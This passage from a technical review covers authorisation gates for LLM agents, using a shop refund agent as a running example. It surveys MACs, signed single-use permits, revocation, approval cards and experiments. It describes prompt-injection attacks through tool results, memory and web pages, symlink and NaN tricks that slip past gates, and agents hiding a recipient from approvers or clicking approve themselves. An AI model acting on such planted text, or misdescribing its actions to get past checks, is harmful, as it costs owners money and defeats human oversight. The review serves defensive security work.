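Code outside the model can check records before they enter the context, or calls before they run. Leong built both kinds of check. In the first, every legitimate memory record has a MAC, and code drops any record whose MAC is missing or wrong before the model sees it. This check covers only memory records, so a false approval in a tool result still gets through unless the developer checks tool results as well.

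Checking records alone cannot protect the refund agent, because the customer's messages have to reach the model and the customer can write anything in them. A check on the model's calls covers every source of false approvals, because a false approval costs the shop money only if the model makes a refund call.

Leong simulated the first kind of check on 37 models by replacing planted text in prepared conversations with a notice that verification had failed. The average rate of unauthorised calls across the models fell from 45.2% to 2.5%. When the replaced text had been in a memory record or a tool result, none of the 10,245 responses made the call, although these came from only two different prompts.

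Some models still made the call in other conversations. When the planted text had been in a queue of maintenance tasks, GPT-4o-mini made it every time, even though only the legitimate tasks and the failure notice remained. Checking records can reduce bad proposals, and perhaps false promises to customers, but the shop still needs a check on the refund call.

Rajagopalan and Rao (2026), in *Protecting Context and Prompts*, combine both kinds of check by signing the agent's whole history. In their "authenticated prompts", each instruction carries a signature, a link to the instruction it came from and the user's original request. A new instruction that the agent derives may use only the resources that the parent instruction, the tool and the organisation all allow. An agent therefore cannot gain permissions by breaking a forbidden task into smaller instructions.

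Their authenticated context protects the agent's stored history with a chain of hashes:

*H*<sub>*n*+1</sub> = SHA256(*H*<sub>*n*</sub> ‖ *σ* ‖ result).

Here *H*<sub>*n*</sub> is the hash of the history so far, *σ* is the signature on the request that produced the new result, and ‖ means concatenation. If someone alters an earlier entry, the later hashes no longer match. The context can also contain attestations, which are cryptographic proofs that a particular step took place. A tool can refuse to run without one showing that somebody granted approval.

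The chain shows that nobody has changed the history since the system recorded it, but not that the results in it were true. If the order lookup returns a delivery note with a false approval, the chain records the note as the genuine result of an authorised lookup. The design protects the refund only if the payment tool requires an attestation that the policy engine alone can issue. Rajagopalan works at MACAW Security, and the design extends a platform of the same name.

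### A shared key or a key pair

A MAC is adequate if the shop has only one gate, since an intruder who controls that gate can already make payments without a permit. A MAC is riskier if several gates share a key, because an intruder who controls the warehouse's gate could then issue permits for refunds. The shop can avoid this by giving each gate its own key, or by using digital signatures so that the gates hold only a public key.

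Signatures also help in disputes. Kodathala notes that a MAC cannot prove to a third party who issued a message, because anyone who holds the key could have produced it. The shop should use signatures if it might need to prove to its bank that the policy engine approved a payment. A MAC is enough if the shop runs both the engine and the gate and only needs to detect tampering between them.

### Where the gate runs

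According to *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, the gate can run inside the application, as a separate program on the same machine or on a central server. All three offer the same protection if every call passes through the gate and the policy stays out of the model's reach. Kodathala argues for a separate machine, because an attacker who compromises the agent's process also compromises any permission system inside it.

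Where the gate should run depends largely on the agent's tools. A refund agent that can only look up orders and request refunds has no obvious way to alter the gate's code. A coding agent that can run commands may be able to edit the gate or its policy if they are on the same machine, so it needs a gate on a different one.

Running the gate on a separate machine is not enough if the agent can bypass it. Kodathala connected two agent runtimes to an external gate but left their built-in tools for commands, files and the web switched on. The model used those tools to carry out the sensitive action and never contacted the gate.

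Kodathala offers three remedies. A program can check the agent's configuration for overlapping tools, or the developer can put the agent on a network whose only exit is the gate. The strongest remedy is to keep passwords and access keys on the gate, which uses them only after it has allowed a call. If the refund agent's machine has no key to the payment system, the agent cannot pay anyone even if it finds another tool.

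### Blocking calls that models actually make

A gate lets the system carry out a model's proposed action only if the action is authorised. Without one, the system carries out every action the model proposes. Choi and colleagues compared the two setups in separate runs of 128 episodes each, using a Qwen model. The model attempted eight unauthorised actions in each run, and the system carried out all eight without the gate and none with it. The model never got both halves of a test pair right in either run, so the gate did not improve its judgement.

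Kodathala tested 15 models with eight attacks, running each attack five times and counting an attempt if the model made the dangerous call at least once. Among the models that completed all eight attacks, refusal rates ranged from 38% to 100%. The gate blocked every attempt, but Kodathala acknowledges that this follows directly from the policy, which always denied the caller the dangerous tools. The experiment is more useful as evidence that differences between models stop mattering once the gate decides.

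Kodathala's gate also checks who is asking. Each user signs their messages with a personal key, and the gate bases the authority for a tool call on the most recent message it has verified. The gate therefore still treats a customer who writes "I am a manager" as a customer.

To measure what this adds, Kodathala applied three policies to nine cases reconstructed from real agent failures. The full policy blocked all nine, one that checked only the arguments of each call blocked four, and one based only on delegated credentials blocked none. In the five cases that the argument check missed, an impostor used a tool that the real owner also needed, so the arguments alone could not show whether to allow the call. Kodathala wrote simplified versions of the two alternatives, so the comparison shows what each component contributes rather than how well rival products work.

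Leong ran 1,350 sandbox trials with GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, 50 per model in each of nine scenarios. In five scenarios, Leong presented records that were forged, altered, stale, reused or unsigned. The code rejected all 750 of these records before calling the model.

In the other 600 trials, the model could request deletions in a real directory. The system issued tokens that allowed deletion only within one folder and never showed them to the model. It compared each token with the file path in the model's call. In one scenario the system issued no token, and the gate refused all 123 deletion attempts. In others, the models tried 83 times to delete something outside the permitted folder, and the gate refused each time. Leong compared the directory before and after each trial and found that no file outside a token's scope had disappeared.

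These results show that the code worked as Leong designed it, but not how well it would resist a determined attacker. A correct MAC check rejects a wrong tag every time, so an attacker would look for mistakes elsewhere in the code. Leong prepared another 473 attacks, but only 33 of them tested the gate. The gate also allows misuse within a valid token's scope by design.

### Catching an action in disguise

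In 34 of the 83 attempts outside the permitted folder, the model used a symbolic link (a file that points to another location) that was inside the folder but pointed outside it. An earlier version of Leong's gate checked only the text of the path and would have allowed all 34 deletions. The version in the trials worked out where the link led before deciding. If the gate and the tool interpret an action differently, a valid permit can lead to the wrong result, so the algorithm first puts the action in a standard form.

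An early version of ScopeGate had a similar flaw in its limit on payments. It refused any amount greater than the limit, but an attacker could supply "not a number", a special value for undefined results. Checking whether this value is greater than the limit always returns false, so the gate allowed the call. The corrected version requires the amount to be a finite number between zero and the limit.

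The corrected gate refused all 48 attacks in a fixed set, which included look-alike characters and misspelled tool names. In a second test, the attacker was a model that was told why the gate had refused each call. It attempted 29 unauthorised calls in 40 rounds, and the gate refused them all. The second test is better evidence than the fixed set, although a stronger attacker with more attempts might still find a gap.

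### When the model always obeys the attacker

In *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026) compared gates of different strength on 13 tasks. They first tested each gate against 33 disguised attacks, such as adding the attacker to a list of recipients. They then simulated a fully compromised model, which always obeys the attacker and tries every available attack. They classed some actions as severe, such as changing equipment settings or sending confidential data to an outsider.

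| Check on each call | Disguised attacks admitted (of 33) | Episodes with a successful attack | Episodes with a severe action |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, or only in-prompt defences | not tested | 100% | 100% |
| List of allowed tools | 27 | 92% | 62% |
| Simple argument checks | 18 | 92% | 62% |
| Stricter argument checks | 6 | 62% | 8% |
| Permissions limited to the user's task | 1 | 23% | 0% |

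In-prompt defences fail completely here because they rely on the model to cooperate. The strictest gate still stopped every severe action. The attacks that got past it, such as putting a false statement in a report the agent was supposed to write, stayed within the permitted task. But simple argument checks protected no better against this attacker than a list of allowed tools did, so developers need to establish more than that a system has a gate.

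Aljumaily and colleagues also ran the tasks with two real models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, for 156 episodes each. With the strictest gate in place, the smaller model proposed the attacker's action in 64% of episodes and the larger in 84%. The gate let the action through in 1.3% and 7.7% of episodes respectively, always in a task where the attacker wanted a false pressure reading in a report. On the larger model, in-prompt labels combined with an attack detector stopped every attack, which the simulation had not predicted. But the attacks were fixed in advance, and neither model is close to the strongest available.

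A human reviewer is not a substitute for a gate. In a further simulation, a simulated reviewer who approved or refused risky actions was the only protection. A compromised model that kept sending requests got a severe action approved in every episode. When the reviewer never tired, the model still succeeded in 92.6% of episodes, because each request had a small chance of being approved. A limit of one approval request per episode reduced this to 17.3%, and the strictest gate prevented severe actions with or without a reviewer.

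Aljumaily and colleagues chose the reviewer's error rate themselves, so the exact percentages mean little. The mechanism is still a concern for the shop, because an agent that can send a manager unlimited requests for the same refund may eventually get one approved by mistake. Code outside the model should therefore limit how many requests the agent can send for each order.

### The cost to legitimate work

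A gate can also block actions that the shop wants. Millstone and colleagues measured both effects with 71 tasks in simulated versions of Jira and ServiceNow, which companies use to track work and support requests. They gave four models a prompt with six rules for handling data, with or without a gate. They counted a security failure if protected data entered the context, an exact protected value appeared in the answer, or the agent completed a forbidden change.

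| Outcome | Rules in the prompt | Same rules plus gate |
|---|---|---|
| Any security failure | 57.6% | 0.2% |
| Protected data entered the context | 52.1% | 0.0% |
| Forbidden change completed | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Requested task completed | 79.1% | 60.9% |
| Allowed work completed safely | 22.0% | 58.9% |

Millstone and colleagues ran 3,621 trials in all, including other combinations of prompt and gate. With each group of related tasks weighted equally, the gate reduced security failures by 41.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 27.7 to 54.9). The researchers work for Redpanda, which runs a fuller version of this gate in production.

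Part of the fall in completed tasks was intended. In 12 of the 71 tasks, the gate was supposed to refuse the request or hold it for approval, and the model that judged the answers counted these as incomplete. But only five tasks were supposed to pass through the gate unchanged, so the experiment cannot show how often a gate would obstruct ordinary work.

In the remaining security failures, the agent inferred withheld information without getting past the gate. In four answers across all the trials with the full gate, it worked out an exact email address from a person's name and the company's usual format. In another trial, which the security measure did not count as a failure, an agent searched a hidden email field with increasingly specific terms and reported how many records matched. The information a gate returns can therefore let a model infer a value that the gate withholds.

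In Kodathala's test on AgentDojo's banking tasks, the gate allowed payments only to known payees. It blocked all seven calls that the models made toward the attacker's goals, but it also blocked a legitimate first payment to someone new. As a result, both models completed 80% of ordinary tasks, down from 100%. The attack had not succeeded against either model without the gate, so in this test the gate made the models less useful without reducing the rate of successful attacks.

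A system with a gate can fail for reasons other than the gate. In Leong's trials, only 120 of 150 legitimate deletion requests led to a deletion. Most of the shortfall came from a limit on the length of the models' output, which cut off some calls. With a higher limit, 144 succeeded.

Kodathala measured at most 0.03 milliseconds for each check, compared with at least 1.1 seconds for the model's response. For the refund agent, the bigger problem is likely to be legitimate requests that the rules did not anticipate, such as one from a customer whose original card has expired. The shop can send these to a member of staff, who can check the new payment details and issue the refund without the agent.

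## Tying each permit to one action and one use

A valid tag shows that the policy engine issued the permit and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the engine evaluated the action the gate is about to carry out. If a permit records only that a manager approved a refund, it can be used for any refund in the shop, including those that no policy check has examined. Even a precise permit can cost the shop money if it works twice or still works after the manager withdraws approval.

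### A genuine token that fits too much

*When Approval Becomes Execution* (Shi and Mou, 2026) describes an attack that needed no forgery, carried out in a competition for attacking agents in a simulated office. When Shi and Mou's agent asked for a protected document, the document service refused and returned a hint that the request needed authorisation. The agent then named a user as the approver and asked the approval service for a token. It passed the token to the document service, which released the document.

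The attack worked on all three targets: reading a top-secret document, exporting it, and reading a confidential staffing plan. Shi and Mou then ran 23 further trials. In nine trials with the original instructions, the agent always obtained and used a token, and it completed the exact operation in eight. It also succeeded in all 12 trials that left out one part of the instructions, including three without any suggestion to request a token, where the service's own hint was apparently enough. The other two trials, which were outside the document service, did not show the pattern.

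The token named an approver and a broad type of resource. The logs contain no check that this approver could authorise this requester to perform this operation on this document, for this recipient and purpose. The evidence comes from three documents in one simulated service, and Shi and Mou did not test a defence.

### What each field prevents

The engine can prevent this by writing the details of its decision into the permit before it computes the tag. The gate then compares each detail with the call and with its own records. For the 350-pound refund, the permit needs these fields:

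| Field | Value in the example | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Digest of the exact action | A hash of the refund call | The gate pays a different amount |
| Requester | The customer, and the agent acting for them | Another customer uses the approval |
| Approver | The manager's staff account | An approval from someone without that authority counts |
| Resource | The order number and the version of its record | The approval pays for another order, or for this one after its details have changed |
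| Recipient | The customer's original card | The money goes to an attacker's account |
| Session | The conversation that led to the request | A copied permit works in another conversation |
| Policy version | The current edition of the refund rules | The permit still works after the shop tightens its rules |
| Expiry | Ten seconds after issue | An unused permit still works months later |
| Single-use number | A random number that no other permit has | The same permit pays twice |

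The digest is *h* = SHA-256(canon(*a*)), where canon(*a*) is the action in standard form and SHA-256 is a hash function for which nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same output. The engine and the gate must produce exactly the same standard form, or the gate will refuse genuine permits, which is safe but inconvenient. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) found that one Microsoft toolkit writes decimal numbers in Python's own format, so three of five sample numbers would have given a different digest in a checker written in another language. The shop avoids this problem by counting in whole pence.

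A digest covers only what the call contains. If a refund call contains an order number and an amount, and the payment code looks up the customer's card afterwards, someone who changes the card on file before the lookup can redirect the money without changing the digest. The permit should therefore state the recipient and the version of the order record separately.

All the fields also have to belong to the same approval. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes a failure that would look like this in the shop. A manager approves the refund, and then the order record changes because the warehouse reports that the machine came back undamaged. A second manager approves the refund on the new record but soon withdraws that approval. The only approval still in force was given for the old record, so none covers the refund on the new one.

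A gate that checks separately for a standing approval and for an approval of the current record will pay if it finds both, even if no single approval is both. If valid(*J*, *i*) means that field *i* of approval *J* passes its check, this gate tests ∀*i* ∃*J* valid(*J*, *i*). It should test ∃*J* ∀*i* valid(*J*, *i*), which requires a single approval that passes every check. To allow this test, each claim carries the identifier of its approval, and the gate rejects any combination of claims from different approvals. Santos-Grueiro demonstrated the failure only in constructed cases.

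### The amount changes after approval

A manager approves a refund of 350 pounds, and the engine issues a permit containing the digest of a call to refund 35,000 pence. Before the payment, the agent submits a call for 45,000 pence with the same permit. The permit is unaltered, so its tag is valid. The gate puts the new call in standard form, computes its digest, finds that it differs from the one in the permit, and refuses the call. Alternatively, the gate can store the approved call and carry out that copy, whatever the agent sends later.

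Popular software for building agents often lacks this check. Kodathala and colleagues examined the approval features of ten agent libraries and products, and could measure in eight whether an approval was tied to the action. Three passed and one passed partly. In the other four, someone could change the action after it was approved. LangGraph and Agno, for example, run the action with whatever arguments the saved session contains when it resumes. An earlier report had listed Agno as vulnerable up to version 3.0.9, but Kodathala and colleagues found that the same substitution still worked on 3.1.3, the latest version they tested.

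Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories for faults since fixed in Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. In 12, the approval never covered what the product did, even though nothing changed between the approval and the action. In one of these, the user approved a command on screen without seeing some of its arguments. In the other five advisories, the approval stayed valid after a change that should have cancelled it, such as a rewritten script or a tightened policy. Thirteen of the 17 concern OpenClaw, so the counts do not show how common the problem is in other products.

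A digest of the call may not be enough. When the script was rewritten, the command to run it stayed the same, so the digest did too. A permit for such a command should also contain a digest of the script.

### The permit is presented twice

The gate keeps a record of every permit's single-use number and refuses a number it has already seen. But suppose two copies of a permit arrive at almost the same time, and two processes of the gate handle them:

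1. Process A looks up the number and finds it unused.
2. Process B looks up the number and also finds it unused.
3. Process A marks the number as used and pays 350 pounds.
4. Process B marks the number as used and pays another 350 pounds.

Both processes checked the number before either had recorded its use. The gate therefore needs to check the number and mark it as used in one indivisible step. In a database, a single instruction can mark the number as used only if it is still unused, and report whether anything changed. The database applies such instructions to a record one at a time, so only one process gets a report that the status changed, and only that process pays.

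The gate can also crash between marking a permit as used and making the payment. If it marks the permit first, the customer gets nothing, and if it pays first, the permit can be used again. Changing the order does not solve this because the gate's database and the payment company's system generally cannot update together.

Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, deal with it by giving each permitted use three states. The system records the use as issued, then as prepared just before it contacts the payment company, and as committed once it has a receipt. The move from issued to prepared is the indivisible step. It also fixes an idempotency key, a label that the payment company uses to recognise a repeated request:

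*k* = *H*(*ν* ‖ *j* ‖ tool),

where *H* is a hash function, *ν* identifies the authorisation and *j* is the number of the use. After a crash, the gate sends the same request with the same key, and the payment company returns the earlier result instead of paying again. If the payment company ignores the key, the gate can still limit how often it starts a payment, but it cannot rule out a double payment after a crash.

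### A fresh permit for an old approval

Single-use permits can still lead to two payments if the engine issues two permits. In an example from Xu and colleagues, a user confirms one transfer of 500 dollars. The transfer succeeds, but the reply gets lost, so the agent requests the transfer again. If the engine records only which permits have been used, it issues a new one, and the agent sends the money a second time.

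The refund agent could do the same. The engine normally checks whether the customer has already had a refund. But if the payment company's reply is lost, the shop's records may not show the refund yet, while the manager's approval is still there.

The remedy is to attach the limit to the manager's decision. Xu and colleagues define an authorisation as *α* = (*σ*, *e*, *b*), where *σ* is the action, *e* is the particular confirmation that a person gave, and *b* is how many times the action may happen. The database allows only one record for each pair of *σ* and *e*, so a repeated request returns the existing record and never a new allowance. A new session or a different worker does not count as a new authorisation either. This gives

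*N*<sub>effect</sub> ≤ *N*<sub>admit</sub> ≤ *N*<sub>issue</sub> ≤ *b*,

where the three counts are payments made, payments started and permits made available. The inequality on the left depends on the idempotency key. If the customer is really owed a second refund of 350 pounds, the manager has to approve it separately.

Xu and colleagues tested how often agents repeat an action when its outcome is uncertain, using 282 high-risk actions and agents from three model families. The agents proposed an equivalent action again in 4,036 of 10,152 runs (39.8%). The rate was 58% after a lost reply, 46% after a timeout, 31% after an ambiguous result and 24% after a restart or a handover to another agent. Every run contained such a fault, so these figures do not measure how often agents repeat actions in ordinary work.

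An issuer that tracked only individual tokens created a new one for every repeated request. The researchers' own design, CapLease, never did, and neither did a comparison system that kept the same records on a server and sent the executor only a reference to them. The protection therefore comes from the records, and an organisation with a good database needs no special kind of token. The researchers also killed and restarted processes in 12,000 tests and found no duplicate payments, as long as the receiving system honoured the idempotency key.

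The system has to recognise when two calls mean the same thing. With rules written for each tool, it failed to match 0.9% of 324 equivalent pairs, down from 13.9% without them, and it never treated two different actions as the same. The trusted descriptions of the tools also have to be correct. When the researchers wrongly marked tools with side effects as read-only, 97% of their security test cases ended in an unsafe action.

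In five of the libraries that Kodathala and colleagues examined, the record of a used approval is part of the agent's saved session. If someone restores an earlier copy of the session, the approval works again. The shop should therefore keep its record of used numbers outside anything that the agent or its operator can roll back.

### The manager withdraws approval before payment

A manager approves a refund at 10:00 and withdraws the approval at 10:02. At 10:03 the gate receives the permit, which lasts five minutes and so has not expired. Its tag is valid, its digest matches the call and nobody has used it. Only the manager's own record shows the withdrawal, so the gate has to read that record at the time of payment.

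The timing of this check matters for the same reason as with repeated permits. If the gate reads the record and then pays, the manager can withdraw approval between the two steps. Santos-Grueiro requires the check to be part of the same indivisible operation as the change it protects. When the shop keeps approvals and payments in one database, the gate can lock the approval record, confirm that the approval stands, mark the permit as used, record the payment as started and release the lock. A withdrawal needs the same lock, so it takes effect either before these steps or after them. If it comes after, the shop can tell the manager that the payment has already started.

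When approvals are in a different system, no single lock covers both systems. The approval system can instead issue a reservation, a short-lived permit for one exact action that the gate uses up as it makes the change. A reservation may still work after the manager withdraws approval. If it lasts *τ* seconds and each system's clock is within *ε* seconds of the true time, the gate can use it at most *τ* + 2*ε* seconds after issue. With a ten-second reservation and clocks accurate to half a second, the gate could still make the change up to 11 seconds after the manager withdraws approval. A shorter reservation shortens this delay, but more legitimate payments will miss the deadline. The two systems would have to coordinate each payment to make withdrawal immediate.

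Santos-Grueiro compared several checks in 300 runs where a language model prepared a change to a support ticket. A check that only confirmed the ticket was still the same let the change through whenever the approval had been withdrawn. Rereading the approval just before the change caught earlier withdrawals but missed later ones. The reservation design blocked the change in both cases and still allowed a change that had a second, valid approval. Every withdrawal came before the approval system issued the reservation, so the runs did not test the remaining gap, withdrawals after that point.

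Telling the model that approval has been withdrawn helps, but less reliably. In another experiment, five models worked on tasks whose instructions allowed a change only while the approval and the conditions behind it held. Partway through, the owner withdrew the approval or changed one of those conditions. The table shows how often the agent completed the task without authorisation when nothing outside the model checked the change. Most cells are out of 36 runs, but Claude Fable 5 has fewer because its provider refused some requests.

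| Model | No signal | Notice of the change | Status tool available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 | 26 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 |

The three strongest models almost always stopped when they received a notice, but of the five models, only GPT-5.6 Sol regularly used the status tool to check for itself. A notice also comes too late if the model has already made its call. In tests with LangChain, approvals lapsed while calls were waiting to run, and the model had no further turn before they ran. LangChain carried out all 28 of these calls, while an added check refused all 28 in matching runs.

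Santos-Grueiro identified unauthorised changes with a program that was written separately from the added check and read only the owners' logs. When an approval in the tests covered one exact version of a whole record, a change to a field the agent had never read led to 16 unnecessary refusals across the five models. The shop should tie the approval to the price, the delivery status and earlier refunds, so that an edit to a delivery note does not cancel the approval.

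### What the manager sees

A permit can match an action exactly even though the manager never meant to approve that action. This can happen when the agent writes the description the manager reads. For example, the agent might request a refund to a new card but describe it as a routine refund for a broken coffee machine, without mentioning the card. The manager approves the refund based on that description, and the permit covers the payment to the new card.

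European payment rules require an approval code to be tied to the amount and payee that the payer sees, so changing either makes the code invalid. Kodathala and colleagues extend this rule to every detail of an agent's action. In their system, Agent Step-Up (ASU), a gateway outside the agent puts the agent's call in standard form and builds an approval card from it. Any explanation from the agent appears in a separate box labelled as untrusted. The approver's phone signs the call's digest with a private key that stays on the phone, and the gateway carries out only the call it stored.

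The phone does not display what it signs, so the approver still depends on the gateway to show the right card. The approver must also be able to tell any two actions apart from their cards. In a test of MCP's form for asking users questions, a payment of 10 to one account and a payment of 10,000 to another produced identical requests, and both went through when the user accepted.

The researchers tested the card on 15 language models acting as automatic approvers, using 23 attacks and 11 harmless requests. In one attack, the agent emailed a report to the user's boss as asked, but added a hidden copy to the attacker and left that out of its description. All 15 models approved the email when they saw the agent's description, and all 15 refused it when they saw the card. Across all the attacks, the models caught 30% from the description and 98% from the card.

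The models never refused a harmless request when given only the description, but they refused 16% of them when given the card. Most of these refusals were a fault of the test, because the card showed placeholder text instead of a real message. Without them, the rate would have been 2%.

The researchers tested simulated human approvers on 609 attacks built from AgentDojo, in which the agent falsely described its action as the one the user wanted. An approver who compared the display with the task let through 54% of attacks when the agent wrote the display and 3% with the card. An approver who trusted the agent's explanation whenever it was visible let through 54% even with the card, but 5% once the researchers removed the explanation. No real people took part, so it's unclear how a busy manager would do. The shop can still reasonably leave the agent's explanation off the card, because removing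 it made almost no difference to the language models.

Showing only the amount and the payee, as some banks do, protects less well than showing the full card. When descriptions were honest, a simulated approver who could overlook small differences let through 20% of attacks with the shorter display and 6% with the full card. For a refund, the card should also show the order, the reason and any earlier refunds.

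### An Internet-Draft for signed permits

Munoz (2026) proposes a common format for permits in *A SCITT Profile for Pre-Execution AI Action Authorization Records*. SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust) is an Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) framework for publishing signed statements that others can check. Version 01 of the draft, posted on 19 July 2026, was the latest as of 20 July and expires on 19 January 2027.

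The document is an individual Internet-Draft, which is not a standard. Anyone can submit one, and according to the notice at its start, this one should be cited only as "work in progress". Munoz works at Keel API, which develops the software the draft describes.

A permit in this format records a decision (allow, deny or challenge), the subject, the resource, the action, the policy and its version, the creation time and a digest of the request. A permit derived from another must also include evidence that lets a checker confirm it grants no more than its parent. After the action, the issuer signs a second record with digests of the request it sent and the responses.

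The required fields do not include an approver, a session, an expiry time or a single-use number, although an implementer may add more fields. The digest cannot replace the single-use number, because the software removes timestamps and idempotency keys before computing it, so that a retry gives the same digest as the original. A second, unauthorised refund of the same amount could therefore have the same digest as the first.

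The draft is also mainly a format for evidence. The existing software copies the request's digest from the permit into the second record, so a match between the two does not prove what was sent. The software does compare the actual request with the permit before sending it, but only for traffic that passes through the company's own service. In version 01, Munoz narrowed version 00's claim to provide independent proof that the authorised request was the one sent. The software does not yet produce signatures in the format the draft requires.

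A shop could use these records to show an auditor which refunds its engine had allowed. It would still need its own gate to enforce expiry, single use and withdrawal. The records also would not show a refund that nobody logged, so the shop would have to compare them with the payment company's statements.

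## What an authenticated channel leaves unsolved

Suppose the shop now has a gate on every refund, and each permit covers one action and works once. A customer who falsely claims that a manager approved a £350 refund gains nothing. But the shop can still lose money if the gate's rules or records are wrong, if an attacker gets hold of a key, or if a payment bypasses the gate.

### A genuine permission used for the wrong purpose

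In Leong's sandbox trials, the gate blocked every deletion outside the folder covered by a token, but it could not prevent unwanted deletions inside that folder. When the agent received a correctly signed record containing a request for such a deletion, it deleted files in 31 of 42 trials (74%), or 36 with a higher limit on output length.

The gate could not distinguish these requests from ones the owner had approved, because both kinds named files that the token covered. A signature shows who signed a record, but not whether the signer read it carefully or had any right to make the request in it.

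The refund agent has the same weakness below the 200-pound limit. If a customer lies about a broken kettle, the policy engine confirms the price, finds no earlier refund and allows the payment. Narrow permissions reduce the damage, since a permit for one exact refund lets an attacker do less than a token for a whole folder. It also helps if the components that sign records cannot issue permissions, though Leong did not test a component that could do both. Neither measure shows whether the kettle is broken, so the shop still needs evidence such as a photograph or an inspection of the returned item.

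### When an attacker has the signing key

Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026), in *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, tested what still protects a system after an attacker obtains its signing key. In their system, one agent gathers information, a second (the Validator) approves or rejects the task, and a third (the Executor) acts on a database of emails. The Executor checks that there is a valid single-use token tied to the task and that a separate policy allows the action.

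The researchers replaced the Validator with a routine that approved everything and could sign its own tokens. They then ran 60 tasks, 24 of them unsafe, with different combinations of the two checks. With neither check, every unsafe action went ahead. The token check alone made no difference, because the attacker's tokens were valid. The policy check stopped every unsafe action, with or without the token check.

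This result follows almost directly from the design, and the researchers ran each combination only once. They also derived their first policy from the same labels they used to score the results, so they repeated the attack against both checks with a handwritten list of permitted actions. Again, no unsafe action succeeded. But the same team wrote the list and the tasks, so this is not independent evidence that the policy was good.

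The shop's gate should therefore look up the manager's approval in the shop's records even when a permit's tag is valid. It already needs this lookup to catch withdrawn approvals. If a thief uses a stolen key to sign a permit for a refund that nobody approved, the gate finds no matching record and refuses. The lookup doesn't help if the thief can also add a false approval to the records, so the key and the records should be on separate systems with separate passwords. The shop also needs a quick way to replace a stolen key, which Leong's prototype lacked.

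### When the agent can press the approve button

An approval channel is not separate from the agent if the agent can operate it. Some agents control a web browser where their user is already signed in, so they can press any button the user can. In *The Agent Clicks Approve*, Hossen (2026) tested whether text on a web page could lead such agents to approve something their user had never mentioned.

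In one scenario, the user asked for a summary of a page that contained a short note claiming that work could not continue until someone cleared an access review. The agent followed the link to a genuine approval screen and gave an outside program access to the user's account. In the other scenario, the user asked the agent to finish some setup tasks, and the agent registered an attacker-chosen address to receive the account's billing data. Agents using Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 completed the unauthorised action in all 73 runs. With harmless text in place of the note, they attempted it in none of 92 runs.

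Warnings did little to prevent this. Claude Haiku 4.5 approved the access every time, even when the approval screen asked the reader to review the details first. Telling the model that only the user's task could authorise access reduced approvals from 10 out of 10 to 7. On another version of the pages, which labelled the attacker's text as untrusted and used more familiar wording, the same instruction reduced them to 1. A developer who tests only on pages like the second set could greatly overestimate the instruction's effect.

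Hossen's defence puts the check in the service that receives the approval. Before the agent starts, the service gets an "authority envelope" listing the exact approvals named in the user's task. For account access, the envelope specifies the program and the account. The service rejects any request outside the envelope, so nothing on a web page can add to what it accepts.

The agents still sent the unauthorised request in all 70 attack runs with this gate, often more than once, and the service refused every time. All 73 runs in which the user had asked for the action succeeded. The envelope needs to be specific, because one that named only the program would have let through requests for the wrong account. When the task named one account and the page named another, Claude Haiku 4.5 requested access to the account on the page in all five runs.

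Producing the envelope is the difficult part. Hossen's software recognised only two forms of task, and software that handles ordinary requests would sometimes misinterpret them. A vague task produces an empty envelope, so the user has to restate the task in more detail. The service must also recognise that an agent is operating the session and receive the envelope by a path that web pages cannot influence. The tests ran on a local server that never required the user to sign in again or confirm the approval elsewhere.

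If a manager runs the refund agent in a browser that is signed in to the staff system, the agent can approve its own refunds. The staff system would record each approval as the manager's, so the policy engine and the gate would both accept it. The shop should keep the agent out of any session that can approve refunds and have the manager confirm each approval on a separate device.

### Permissions that depend on judgement

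Some permissions are hard to write as fixed rules. A user who asks a coding agent to summarise their tax documents is allowing it to read some files but not others, without listing which. If the agent asks about each file, the user starts to approve requests carelessly. A second model can decide instead, but an attacker may be able to mislead that model too.

Rathee, Stepanov and colleagues (2026), in *Pincer*, reduce this risk with a "digital twin", a separate model that learns from the user's past requests and decides which files the agent may open. It receives three kinds of information:

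- **Trusted context (*T*):** what the user wrote and which permissions the user granted.
- **Sanitised context (*S*):** the requested file's path and a history of file access, with a code in place of each folder and file name. The twin can see that two files share a folder, but a misleading file name tells it nothing.
- **Untrusted context (*U*):** the file's contents, the agent's reason for wanting it and the agent's earlier requests.

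The researchers define "grant integrity" as follows. Let *D* be the decision and *r* the random choices that the model makes while producing it. Then for every *r*,

*D*(*T*, *S*, *U*; *r*) = grant ⟹ *D*(*T*, *S*, ∅; *r*) = grant,

where ∅ means that the untrusted context is empty. Untrusted text can therefore cause a refusal, but it can never obtain access that the twin would otherwise have refused. This applies the rule that unauthenticated text may only restrict an agent to a decision made by a model.

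Pincer meets this definition by holding three votes and granting access only if all three are in favour. In the first, the twin sees only *T* and *S*. In the second, it also sees *U*, so it can apply rules such as refusing files that contain passwords. The third adds a policy that the twin wrote at the start of the task, which makes it harder for an attacker to widen the task gradually. The proof is that access requires the first vote to be in favour, and the twin casts that vote without seeing *U*.

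The first vote can be wrong even when the guarantee holds. The definition covers attacks through untrusted text, but not the twin's own mistakes. The definition also assumes that the user is honest, so in the refund example the customer's messages would have to count as untrusted. The researchers have built the system only for files.

The researchers tested Pincer on 138 attacks and 161 harmless requests, all invented, in the files of a software developer and a lawyer. When the agent asked for a forbidden file, Pincer granted access in 28.4% of the developer's cases and 8.1% of the lawyer's. Four simpler designs granted access in 49 to 64% of the developer's cases and 16 to 33% of the lawyer's. Pincer granted about 90% of legitimate requests in both sets, slightly fewer than most of the simpler designs. The researchers used a different model for each set, so the lawyer's lower rate may be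 due more to the model than to the files. Even an error rate of 8% is too high for a system that approves payments.

### How well guard models apply a permission

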